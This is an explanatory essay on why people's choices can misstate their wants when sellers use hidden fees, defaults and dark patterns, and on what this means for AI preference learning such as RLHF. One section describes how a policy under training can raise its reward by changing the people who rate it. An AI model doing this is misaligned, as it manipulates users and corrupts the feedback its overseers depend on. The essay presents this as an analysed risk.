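# Choices Shaped by Interested Parties, Including the System That Learns from Them

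## Choices as evidence of what people want, and the problem of an interested party

Economists have long treated people's choices as evidence of what they want, and developers of AI systems now do the same with clicks, ratings and comparisons. The method is appealing because wants can't be observed directly. It is less reliable when the choice was influenced by an *interested party*, meaning anyone other than the chooser who gains from one choice over another and can affect how the chooser decides. Examples include a seller who hides a cost and an adviser on commission. An AI system that learns from its users' reactions can also fit the definition.

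Index funds, for example, hold the same shares as a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies. Two funds that follow the same list are therefore nearly the same product, but their prices can differ widely. ThinkAdvisor (2021) reported a ten-year comparison of 64 S&P 500 index funds by Rekenthaler of the research firm Morningstar. The cheapest tenth charged an average of 0.09% of the investment a year, and the most expensive tenth charged 1.23%. An investment of $10,000 gained about $26,500 in the best-performing tenth and about $22,500 in the worst, mainly because of differences in fees and in how closely the funds copied the index. Cheap funds have since become cheaper. WTOP's *10 Best Low-Cost Index Funds to Buy in 2026* (2026) lists a Vanguard fund at 0.04%, which comes to $4 a year on $10,000, compared with $123 at 1.23%.

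If someone buys the $123 fund, the purchase, taken at face value, shows a preference for paying $119 a year more for the same shares. But the record of the purchase would look the same whether the buyer liked the company's telephone service, never saw the cheap fund, misread the fee, or trusted a salesperson.

### Revealed and normative preferences

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates two ideas that economists usually merge. *Revealed preferences* are the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, while *normative preferences* represent the person's actual interests. A researcher can find a preference ranking to fit almost any single purchase, so the fund buyer has a revealed preference for the expensive fund. The claim that the buyer also has a normative preference for it needs separate support.

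People often choose what they want. When a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, Beshears and colleagues see no reason to second-guess the child. They contrast this with a worker who puts all of her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund, when it is actually riskier. The worker's choice therefore probably reflects some confusion about risk as well as what she wants from her savings.

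They list five circumstances in which an observer should be cautious about inferring what people want from what they choose: passive choice (going along with a default), complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. They also describe six ways of estimating normative preferences, but are wary of what a government might do with the estimates. If they had to choose between paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would choose autonomy "without hesitation".

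Beshears and colleagues begin their argument about marketing with Tom Sawyer, who tricked his friends into paying him to let them paint his family's fence. The payments "revealed" a taste for painting fences that Tom had just talked them into. They then turn to S&P 500 index funds, whose fees differ by a factor of about ten. Differences in customer service and other extras do not explain the range. They argue that fees vary partly because fund companies have successfully branded and advertised a commodity, a good that is much the same whoever sells it.

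For Beshears and colleagues, a preference shaped by advertising may still count. Some people prefer Pepsi in double-blind taste tests but buy Coke. If drinking from a Coke bottle makes them feel good, the purchase may not be a mistake, because the feeling is part of what they bought. Choosing the high-fee fund is harder to defend because it is a *dominated* option, meaning that another fund offers the same thing for less. When an asset manager steers clients into a dominated fund, or an employer persuades ordinary workers to hold company stock, Beshears and colleagues argue that economists should ask whether the choice deserves any weight as a guide to the chooser's interests.

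A defender of the fund buyer could fairly reply that a famous name on the annual statement may be worth something to a nervous saver, which would make the fund like the bottle of Coke. Beshears and colleagues give no formal rule for telling the two cases apart. However, *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) found in an experiment that the people who chose high-fee funds sensed that they were making a mistake. Someone who was knowingly buying peace of mind should not feel that way. The evidence of a mistake is stronger in the employer-stock case, because an observer can point to a specific false belief about risk.

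### Errors that do not cancel

People make plenty of mistakes without anyone's help, and many of those mistakes do little to mislead a researcher. If each person's choice equals the best choice plus random noise that averages out to about zero, the average choice of a large group is still informative, even though no individual's choice is reliable. Beshears and colleagues make this point and add that when the errors do not average out to zero, the group's average is misleading too.

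The difference is easy to put in symbols. Write the choice of person *i* as

$$c_i = v_i + e_i + b,$$

where $v_i$ is the choice that would serve the person best, $e_i$ is a random error with mean zero, and $b$ is a push in one direction that everyone receives. Averaging over $n$ people who err independently shrinks the random part in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It leaves $b$ untouched.

Suppose every worker at a firm would do best with 40% of savings in shares, but each misses that figure at random, typically by 20 percentage points in either direction. The average of 100 workers will typically be off by about 2 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.2. If a broker who earns commission on shares persuades every worker to hold 15 points more, the average settles near 55%, and collecting more data only makes a researcher more confident of the wrong number.

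Choices can also be pushed in one direction without an interested party. People who overweight the present will save too little whether or not anyone profits from it. Balanced errors can also produce a lopsided average. Beshears and colleagues treat heavy holdings of employer stock as a likely case of error in one direction, but they note in a footnote that workers might instead err at random in both directions. Since workers cannot hold less than zero stock, only the errors on the high side would show.

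When an interested party shapes people's choices, the errors in what those choices show about their wants tend to favor that party. A party with more to gain can put more effort into influencing choices. It can also change its methods when buyers catch on, whereas errors from inattention don't adapt in this way. Knowing who profits from a choice therefore suggests which way the data may lean, but it doesn't establish that the choice was bad. For example, Vanguard gains when a saver picks its fund, but its interests and the saver's are fairly close because, as WTOP notes, the fund's investors effectively own the company.

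### How AI systems learn preferences from choices

*Preference learning* means estimating what people value from their choices, comparisons or ratings, so that a system can act on the estimate. An online shop that ranks products by past purchases does a simple version of this. The version that matters most for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy, optimal control and computer science.

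Developers use comparisons because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. In the usual set-up Lambert describes, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then commonly reduce the mark to a win for one response. Other systems collect a score from 1 to 5, or a thumbs up or down from someone using the product. Feedback comes from both paid workers with detailed instructions and ordinary users. Developers also use AI models as judges, though it is not public how far the newest systems rely on them.

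To turn comparisons into values, the learner needs an assumption about how values produce choices. The standard one is the *logistic choice model*, which goes by the name Bradley–Terry model when the choices are between pairs. It gives each option a value $v$ and sets

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

If answer A has value 2 and answer B has value 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. If the values are equal, the prediction is 50%, and if A's value is higher by 3, it is about 95%. Only the difference matters, so values of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

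The learner applies this formula in reverse. If people pick A 73 times in 100, it infers that A is worth about 1 unit more than B. The formula treats the 27 choices of B as random mistakes, which become less common as the gap in value grows. Its basic form has no term for a push like the broker's, so the learner counts the effect of any such push as value.

A *reward model* applies the same idea to answers that nobody has compared yet. It is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would like that response. During training, developers penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If it gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B. Developers adjust the function to shrink the total penalty over many comparisons, which *From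 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on differences in reward.

The fitted number measures whatever the judges were responding to, which may not be quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident answer even though it is wrong. If an answer wins 73 comparisons in 100 because it sounds confident, the fitted difference is still 1. Lambert calls a further limit subtle but important. The winning answer was only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may have been wrong.

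The last piece is the *policy*, the rule an AI system uses to pick its actions or responses. For a chatbot, the policy is in effect the language model. RLHF typically starts with a model that can already follow instructions, collects comparisons of its answers, fits a reward model to them, and then uses reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers often repeat these steps. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's language model Llama 2, and explains that comparisons work best when they involve responses from the model being trained or a closely related one.

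### Where the interested party stands

An interested party can enter this process at two points. In one case, it is outside the system that learns from people's choices. A fund company advertises an expensive fund, savers buy it, and a system that had no part in the advertising studies the purchases to work out what savers want. The system has nothing to gain from the fund, but its data are skewed in the company's favour. If it then recommends the fund to other people, it extends the advertising's influence to savers who never saw the ads.

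In the other case, the learner is itself the interested party. This can happen in the loop described above because the policy writes the answers that people compare in the next round. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a policy under optimisation can change the distribution of future comparisons. The system counts as interested here, even if it wants nothing, because training strengthens whatever raised the score, and one way to raise the score is to change the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing training methods can reward this kind of influence because they treat preferences as fixed, when the system's own behaviour may change them.

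### Three routes of influence

Any interested party can influence a choice by changing the options, how the options look, or what the chooser believes or likes. This division adapts one from medical ethics by Mandava and Millum (2013), who distinguish altering a person's options from altering the person's perception of them in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*. They count changes to beliefs and preferences as changes of perception. Splitting that second category is useful for someone trying to learn from the resulting choices, because a misleading display distorts the evidence differently from a change in the chooser's beliefs or preferences.

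Someone can change a person's options without making that person's choice unreasonable. In one of Mandava and Millum's examples, Mudit offers Frank twenty dollars to wash his car, and Frank agrees, though he would not have done it otherwise. Nothing is wrong with the offer or with Frank's decision, but an observer who sees him wash the car and doesn't know about the money will conclude that he enjoys washing cars. In a less innocent example, Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and then pretends to have forgotten his wallet. John pays because the alternative is to leave the bill unpaid. His payment is good evidence that he preferred paying to that alternative, but poor evidence that he wanted to buy Peter dinner.

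The way options are presented can change what people choose, even when the options stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures describe the same risk. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level relies on something similar. The manager has to put some food at eye level, so there is no neutral display that would show what customers truly want. *Choice architecture* means the arrangement of a decision: which options appear, in what order, with what default, and how much effort each one takes. The term therefore covers changes to the options themselves as well as to their presentation.

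The last way an interested party can shape a choice is by changing the beliefs or tastes of the person making it. Bill tells Anne that his broken bicycle is in perfect shape, and she buys it for a hundred dollars. Her purchase reveals a preference for the bicycle Bill described, which does not exist. Persuasion can also change tastes, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, divide models of persuasive communication into those based on information and those based on preferences. The distinction matters for undoing the influence. Anne would presumably want her money back if she learned the truth, which would show what she had wanted all along. A person who has come to like something through years of advertising may learn everything about the campaign and still like it, and then it is unclear whether an observer should estimate the old taste or the new one.

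Influencing a person's beliefs can also make their choice better evidence of what they want. In another of Mandava and Millum's examples, Elizabeth wants company on a ten-mile run and reminds Miguel that the marathon he signed up for is a month away. She has an interest in his answer, but she changes his mind with a true and relevant fact, and his decision to run reflects his goals more closely than a refusal would have. For a system that learns from ratings, however, a high rating counts the same whether the system earned it by informing the user or by misleading them. Carroll and colleagues use a single term, "cognitive state", for everything that affects a person's evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

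## Fees that sellers hide until late in the purchase

A *shrouded fee* is a charge that the seller could show at the start but leaves hidden or hard to notice until late in the purchase. Gabaix and Laibson discuss printer ink as an example in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Over the life of an inkjet printer, the cartridges cost about ten times as much as the machine. In a survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website, that cost was more clicks away from the printer's home page than any other information about the printer. Similarly, about half the respondents to a UK Treasury survey said they did not know at all what their own bank charged for services on their account.

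Gabaix and Laibson argue that firms can often keep a price hidden because some customers never think about it. If every buyer thought it through, hiding a price should fail, because buyers would assume that a price the seller won't show is high. A firm with a good price would therefore publish it, the firm with the next-best price would have to follow, and soon only the firm with the worst price would have anything to hide.

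### A market in which hiding a price pays

In the model, each firm sells a *base good*, such as a hotel room, and an *add-on*, such as phone calls from the room. Firms move first. Each sets a price $p$ for the base good and $\hat p$ for the add-on, then either advertises the add-on price, which costs nothing, or hides it. The add-on price can't exceed a maximum $\bar p$, either because a higher price would make customers complain, leave or find a last-minute way out, or because the law sets a limit.

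Customers then choose a firm. A share $\alpha$ of them are inattentive and compare only base prices unless advertising makes them notice the add-on. The rest are attentive and expect a firm that hides its add-on price to charge the maximum. They can arrange in advance to do without the add-on, as a hotel guest might by bringing a mobile phone. This takes effort worth $e$, which is less than $\bar p$. At the last stage everyone sees the add-on price, and customers who have made no such arrangement pay it.

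Hiding the price is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others carry on, if

$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p}.$$

When production costs nothing, the prices in that equilibrium are

$$\hat p = \bar p, \qquad p = -\alpha \bar p + \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary profit per customer, which falls towards zero as competition gets fiercer. The term $\alpha \bar p$ is what the add-on brings in per customer, averaged over those who pay for it and those who don't. Firms compete for that revenue by cutting the price of the base good, often to below cost.

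If the inattentive share is below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which firms advertise the add-on at $e$ and sell the base good for $-e + \mu$. All consumers then buy both and pay the same total.

Suppose that production costs and ordinary profit are zero, the maximum add-on price is 20, avoiding the add-on takes effort worth 10, and 60% of customers are inattentive. Hiding the price is an equilibrium because the inattentive share is above the threshold of 10/20, or 50%. The base good sells for 12 below cost, so a bank in this position would pay people $12 to open an account. The table compares its customers with those of an honest rival that sells everything at cost, which is zero here.

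| | Inattentive customer, hidden fee | Attentive customer, hidden fee | Customer of an honest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base good | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Add-on | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort of avoiding the add-on | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total cost to the customer | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Firm's profit | 8 | −12 | 0 |

Inattentive customers pay 8 in total, and attentive ones have a net gain of 2. The firm loses 12 on each attentive customer and makes 8 on each inattentive one, so it breaks even when 60% of its customers are inattentive.

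Suppose the honest rival advertises a warning about the other firm's fee. An inattentive customer who takes in the warning learns that the add-on costs 20 and that 10 worth of effort will avoid it. Switching to the rival is worth 0 to this customer, while staying and avoiding the fee is worth 2, so the customer stays. The rival has made the customer 10 better off and cost the other firm 20 in revenue, but has gained nothing itself. To win the customer, it would have to make an offer worth more than 2, which would mean selling at a loss.

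Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*, and they see it in investment funds too. A company that taught savers how much fees matter would steer them toward index funds, a competitive market with little profit.

The curse depends on how many customers are inattentive. If only 40% were, the base good would sell for 8 below cost. A customer who spent 10 avoiding the add-on would end up 2 worse off, so the honest rival would win that customer. Even above the threshold, hiding isn't inevitable. With 60% inattentive, the market has another equilibrium, with open prices, if advertising would get through to more than one in six of the inattentive customers. The model shows that competition can leave hidden fees in place, but not that it always will.

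### What the sales record would suggest

In the worked example, all customers have the same tastes. Any of them could have avoided the add-on for 10, but 60% paid 20 for it because they hadn't thought of it in time. An observer who saw only this firm's sales would see that 60% bought the add-on and 40% didn't. The logistic choice model would then put the add-on's value at about 0.4 units above its price, and the obvious explanation for the split would be that some people like the add-on more than others.

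Like John's payment for dinner, these purchases show only that paying was better than whatever alternative was left by then. The choice of firm is also misleading, because everyone picks the firm with the hidden fee over the honest rival, and so it looks as if people dislike all-inclusive prices. The choice is sound for the attentive 40%, because the other customers subsidise them. The rest pay 8 for something they could have had for nothing. Nobody can separate the two groups using a record that doesn't show who was attentive.

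Gabaix and Laibson suggest a way to detect whether customers are overlooking a fee. If customers buy an add-on because they want it, those who have just bought it should be more likely to buy it next time than those who haven't. If they buy it because they didn't notice the fee, recent buyers may be less likely to buy it again, because they now know about the fee.

### Ticket fees on StubHub

StubHub, a large American ticket resale website, ran an experiment that shows how much the timing of a fee can change what people buy. From January 2014 the site had included all fees in the prices it first displayed. Between 19 and 31 August 2015, it showed a randomly chosen half of its US visitors only the sellers' list prices until checkout, where it added a fee of about 15%. Several million people took part, and the full price of any given ticket was the same for both groups.

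Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) report in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that visitors in the hidden-fee group spent almost 21% more during the experiment than visitors who saw full prices from the start. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once. Those who bought spent 5.4% more than buyers in the other group and were more likely to choose seats in the first four rows.

Hiding the fee leads people to choose better seats because the fee is a percentage of the ticket price. Someone willing to spend $100 in total picks a ticket listed at $100 and finds at checkout that it costs $115. To stay within $100, the buyer would have to return to the listings and find a ticket at about $87. Fewer than a quarter of the people in the hidden-fee group went back. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to more expensive tickets and the rest to additional purchases.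 They call this a minimum because the extra buyers attracted by the lower listed prices probably chose cheaper seats, which would have lowered the average price.

StubHub could fairly point out that everyone saw the full price before paying. But buyers were assigned to the two displays at random, so if people wanted the $115 seat at $115, those who saw that price from the beginning should have picked it just as often. Their choices are better evidence of what buyers wanted because they knew the full price throughout. With data from both groups, a learner could also estimate how much showing the fees late had added to sales and adjust for it.

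Clicks would mislead a learning system more than purchases would. People in the hidden-fee group first selected tickets that were almost 19% more expensive, but the gap narrowed to just under 7% by the time of purchase because many people gave up when the fee appeared. The hidden-fee group was also about 19% more likely to select a ticket, but almost 45% less likely to complete the purchase once at the checkout.

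The experiment had some flaws. Software faults skewed the random assignment, and Blake and colleagues dropped about a third of the traffic from their main analysis, though the results hold with it included. People who switched from a laptop to a phone could also have landed in the other group. An earlier StubHub trial avoided that problem by randomising whole events. In 2012 the site showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and customers were roughly 12% less likely to buy tickets for them. The trial was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076), but it is consistent with the larger experiment's results.

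Hiding a fee does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues discuss an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2019) on more than 34,000 online customers of a German cinema, in which the surcharge for 3D films was hidden until checkout. More people began a purchase, but more also abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out. The results may differ because a cinema offers less room for trading up to better seats than a stadium does, and because a buyer who has settled on one film has little searching to redo. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

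Shipping charges on the auction site eBay work in a similar way. Hossain and Morgan (2006) and Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010) found in experiments that buyers responded more to an item's price than to its shipping cost. A buyer who cared only about the total would treat the two alike. A bidder who values a game at $20 but overlooks $4 of shipping can end up paying $24, which overstates the game's value to that person by $4.

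Unlike the add-on in the worked example, StubHub's fee is one buyers can't avoid, which Gabaix and Laibson call a surcharge. In their basic model, everyone has to buy from some firm, and competition lowers the base price by the full amount of the surcharge. They add that when people can choose not to buy at all, a hidden cost will lead some to buy who would have been better off not buying. StubHub's 14.1% increase in buyers looks like this effect, although the experiment can't show which of the extra buyers regretted going.

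### Sellers who misread each other's prices

Sellers also learn from the market. After StubHub moved its whole site to hidden fees in September 2015, people with front-row tickets became more likely to list them there. Someone looking at the site later would have seen buyers choosing better seats and sellers supplying them, and might have mistaken this for a change in taste.

Hosts on the rental site Airbnb set a nightly price and, if they wish, a cleaning fee, which the site used to reveal late in the booking. In January 2019, under pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began including the fee in the prices it showed users in the European Union. *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2025) found that hosts who charged no cleaning fee raised their nightly prices by 6–7% after the change.

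Their explanation is that these hosts had been comparing their own prices with only the visible part of other hosts' prices. Suppose two similar flats cost £100 a night, and one also charges a cleaning fee that works out at £20 a night. The host with no fee, like the guests, sees two flats at the same price. Once the site shows the total, that host sees that the other flat costs £120 and realises there is room to charge more.

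Tran and colleagues used data on London listings from 2018 and 2019. About 27% of listings never charged a cleaning fee, and their hosts tended to be less professional. The price rise came immediately after the change, among the listings that now looked cheapest compared with their neighbours, and did not appear in New York, where the fees stayed hidden. Hosts with many European guests also cut their cleaning fees, but only by about 1–1.5%. Airbnb did not randomise the change, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from StubHub, though the timing and the comparison with New York make a coincidence less likely. It suggests that showing full prices doesn't benefit every buyer, because guests who had been booking with hosts who charged no fee ended up paying more.

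### Competition and experience as remedies

Economists have two standard reasons to doubt that hidden fees can last: an honest competitor should be able to take the customers away, and customers should learn to expect the fees.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued StubHub in April 2026. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that StubHub gave up all-inclusive prices in 2015 because they put it at a disadvantage against sites that still hid their fees. It also quotes the line "Lowest lead-in price wins" from an internal document dated June 2025. These allegations were part of a lawsuit that StubHub settled, but they fit the company's own experiment. All-inclusive prices made StubHub's tickets look more expensive than its rivals'. This isn't quite the curse of debiasing, since ticket buyers can't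 avoid the fee.

Even if fees stay hidden, competition may return the money to customers through lower base prices. In the model, each unit of average add-on revenue lowers the base price by one unit, so customers as a group get the money back, although inattentive customers still lose and attentive ones gain. The CARD Act of 2009, which limited the fees that US credit card companies could charge, offers a test. If competition had been returning the fees, the companies should have raised other charges to compensate. Agarwal and other economists estimated that the limits saved consumers about $12 billion a year, and they found no offsetting increase in interest charges. The card companies had apparently been keeping the money during the period studied, though the economists could not examine the longer run.

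Experience poses a more serious threat to hidden fees. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to customers who meet the same add-on repeatedly. If everyone faces it $T$ times, and inattentive customers pay $T_m$ times before they catch on, the condition for hiding becomes

$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p} \cdot \frac{T}{T_m}.$$

Suppose the fee in the worked example is charged every month for a year. If inattentive customers notice it after six months, the threshold rises from 50% to 100%, and hiding the price no longer works, however many of them there are. If 60% of customers are inattentive, hiding the price works only if they keep paying for more than ten of the twelve months. Hiding fees therefore works only when customers learn slowly or new ones keep arriving.

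About two thirds of the people in StubHub's 2015 experiment had no recorded earlier visit, and hiding the fee raised their spending by 21.5%. Among people with ten or more visits, the increase was still 15.1%. Blake and colleagues treat this comparison as suggestive, because frequent visitors may differ from newcomers in other ways and the site loses track of people who clear their cookies. They also compared buyers after the experiment, when everyone began to see the fee late. Buyers who already had ten days' experience of late fees spent about as much as those seeing them for the first time. Knowing that a fee is coming may not help much if the buyer still has to work out the total for each seat.

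Credit-card customers seem to learn to avoid fees. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013) studied about 128,000 accounts at a large US bank between 2002 and 2004. Customers with new accounts paid about $14 a month in fees for paying late, exceeding the credit limit and withdrawing cash, and the amount fell by about 75% over the first four years. Someone who had paid a late fee one month was 40% less likely than the average customer to pay one the next month. Gabaix and Laibson's test is designed to detect this reversal, which a fixed difference in taste between customers would not produce.

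Agarwal and colleagues estimate, however, that the effect of having paid a fee fades by 10–20% a month, so at most about 28% of it remains after a year. Higher-income customers learned more than twice as fast as lower-income ones and forgot more slowly. The bank's records don't show what anyone knew or noticed, so Agarwal and colleagues describe their findings as suggestive correlations.

In a later British study, *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) examined about 243,000 new credit cards from five companies. Late fees again fell steeply over the first months, but the whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments after missing a due date. The others kept incurring late fees at a rate of about 20% a month. They were not short of money and used their cards about as much as those who set up automatic payments, but they tended to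 live in areas with lower incomes and less education.

The two studies cover different countries and periods, and automatic payment was not yet widespread during the American one. Together they suggest that experience solves much of the problem for some people but very little of it for others. An analyst who saw only the falling average would conclude that customers in general were learning, and might then assume that people who still paid the fees did so deliberately because they didn't mind them.

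Sellers can also change the fee. Gabaix and Laibson expect customers to gradually learn about any particular hidden charge, and its price to fall. Meanwhile, firms invent new charges or turn to other methods, such as making a service hard to cancel.

### US rules on hidden fees

The main federal rule is the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, which took effect on 12 May 2025. It covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. A business that displays any price for these must show the total price clearly and more prominently than other pricing information. The total includes every mandatory charge, with limited exceptions. The FTC first proposed a rule for all industries but narrowed it before approving it 4–1, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging*.

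StubHub had told the FTC that it supported a federal rule. This made commercial sense given its experience in 2015, because a company that loses business by being the only one to show full prices is less likely to lose it when competitors must do the same. Yet the FTC alleges that StubHub planned to comply late, partly because the National Football League was releasing its schedule that week, which brings the site some of its heaviest traffic. On 14 May 2025, for example, StubHub advertised a ticket at $236 and then added a fee of $59, or 25%. The FTC announced that StubHub agreed in April 2026 to pay $10 million, which will go to people who bought tickets between 12 and 14 May 2025. The order also forbids StubHub to display a price for any good or service without clearly disclosing the total. The FTC had warned StubHub the year before that businesses that break the rule can face civil penalties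 of up to $53,088 per violation.

Requirements vary in other industries. A general ban on deceptive practices lets the FTC act against any business that misrepresents a price. Since 2012, airlines have had to include fees in their advertised prices. Some states also require all-inclusive prices, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *StubHub Gets Ticketed by the FTC* notes that some of their laws are stricter and broader than the federal rule.

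The federal rule deals with fees that every buyer must pay, like those in the StubHub experiment. It largely leaves alone fees that customers can avoid if they think of them, like those in Gabaix and Laibson's main model. A hotel must include compulsory charges in the advertised price of a room, but not charges for phone calls or room service. The rule doesn't apply to printer ink or bank charges. Gabaix and Laibson doubted that disclosure could work for banks, because a bank account has many possible fees and no single figure summarizes them as cost per page does for ink.

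A government could limit the fees instead, as Singapore did for international calls from hotel phones. Gabaix and Laibson were wary of this too, since such limits often do unintended harm. But their model suggests that a limit can also help honest rivals win customers by explaining the fee. In the worked example, cutting the maximum add-on price from 20 to 15 would raise the threshold from 50% to 67%, so a rival could then do this even with 60% of customers inattentive.

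## Defaults, menus and obstacles designed by sellers

Hiding a fee changes what a buyer knows about the price. A seller can also make one option take less effort or attention to choose than the others. The seller can preselect an option, leave an alternative off the page, give a button a misleading label, or make a service harder to leave than to join. These tactics may change what buyers choose even when they value the product as much as before.

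### Defaults in retirement plans

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new workers had to sign up, 25–43% were in the plan six months after starting. When the company enrolled them and let them opt out, 86–96% were. An analyst inferring what workers wanted from these records would conclude that most didn't want the plan under the first default and that nearly everyone did under the second. Three of the companies also contributed generously to the plan, so many of the workers who never signed up were turning down extra pay.

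People stay with defaults partly because they procrastinate. Joining a plan means filling in forms, and waiting one more day makes almost no difference, so a worker who intends to join can put it off for months. At one company, two thirds of surveyed workers said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Other workers treat the default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it had thought it through. The enrolment figures show that a passive choice can reveal very little about what a worker wants, though they don't measure how much anyone saved in the long run.

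An employer that matches its workers' savings pays more when more of them join, so automatic enrolment costs it money, at least in the short run. It also moves workers toward saving more, which many of them say they want to do. A company whose free trial turns into a paid subscription relies on the same inertia but profits from it directly, because it collects a monthly fee from anyone who forgets to cancel.

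### An experiment with search engines

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. To measure the effect of default status, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 desktop internet users and recorded their searches through a browser extension. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

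The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Microsoft's Bing. Taken alone, this suggests that Google's default position hardly matters, because almost everyone who has Google as their default would choose it anyway.

In another group, the researchers offered people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. Nobody paid them to keep Bing after that or told them to switch back, but 66% of those who had accepted were using it after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. In a survey at the end, 38% of the people who had kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

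The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose a search engine. Of the Google users who had switched, 33% stayed with Bing, well below the 60% who were still using it after two weeks when nobody asked them to choose. The difference is a rough estimate of how much inertia increases the share who stay, although more people accepted the two-day offer and the two sets of users may differ somewhat.

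The experiment also shows that a default like Google's on browsers can keep people from finding out how good an alternative is. Two thirds of the people who actively chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. When a Google user picks Google without having tried Bing, the choice reflects a belief about Bing that may be wrong. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share of desktop search from 11% to 24%, which would still leave Google far ahead. Their participants were richer and better educated than US adults in general, and the experiment did not cover phones.

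### Menus, labels and effort

The number of options on a menu can affect whether people choose at all. Beshears and colleagues cite research on American retirement plans in which every ten additional funds was associated with participation 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. That is only a correlation, but they also describe two firms that offered workers who hadn't enrolled a simple way to do so, with a preselected contribution rate and investment mix. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the other options remained available.

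A seller can also leave out the option that would suit the customer best, such as the cheaper of two plans. Adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than the one the seller wants to sell, can make the seller's preferred option look better even if nobody picks the decoy. The order of the options also matters. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment on Google and Bing in which a search result's position affected how often people clicked on it, especially when there were many results.

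A person who clicks a button with a misleading label may not want what the click does. A shopper who presses a button marked "free delivery" presumably wants free delivery. If the button also starts a subscription, the click is weak evidence that the shopper wants the subscription.

Unequal effort relies on the same procrastination as a default. Suppose a subscription costs $15 a month but is worth only $5 to a customer, who would pay $12 to avoid the trouble of cancelling. Suppose too that the customer gives future losses half the weight of present ones, as in an example Beshears and colleagues use. Cancelling today means $12 of trouble now. Waiting a month means losing $10 and then facing the same $12 of trouble, and half of that $22 is $11, so waiting looks slightly better. The comparison is the same every month, so after a year the customer has paid $180 for something worth $60, while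 always intending to cancel soon. If the trouble of cancelling were equivalent to only $4, the customer would weigh $4 for cancelling now against $7 for waiting, and would cancel at once.

Researchers call interfaces of this kind *dark patterns*. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines them as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. The paper's first experiment compared three designs that presented the same offer. American adults answered questions about privacy and were then offered identity-theft protection, free at first and then billed monthly. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

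| Design | What participants saw | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A plain choice between accepting and declining | 11.3% |
| Mild | Acceptance preselected and marked as recommended, with extra screens for anyone who wanted to decline | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The mild design, then pages of information with a countdown before people could move on, and a confusingly worded final question | 41.9% |

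Nearly as many people accepted when the quoted monthly price was higher, which is hard to explain if they were weighing the service against its cost. The aggressive design annoyed people, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash. The mild design also worked especially well on less educated participants. A company that cares about its reputation might therefore choose the mild design. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested such techniques separately and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way were among the most effective.

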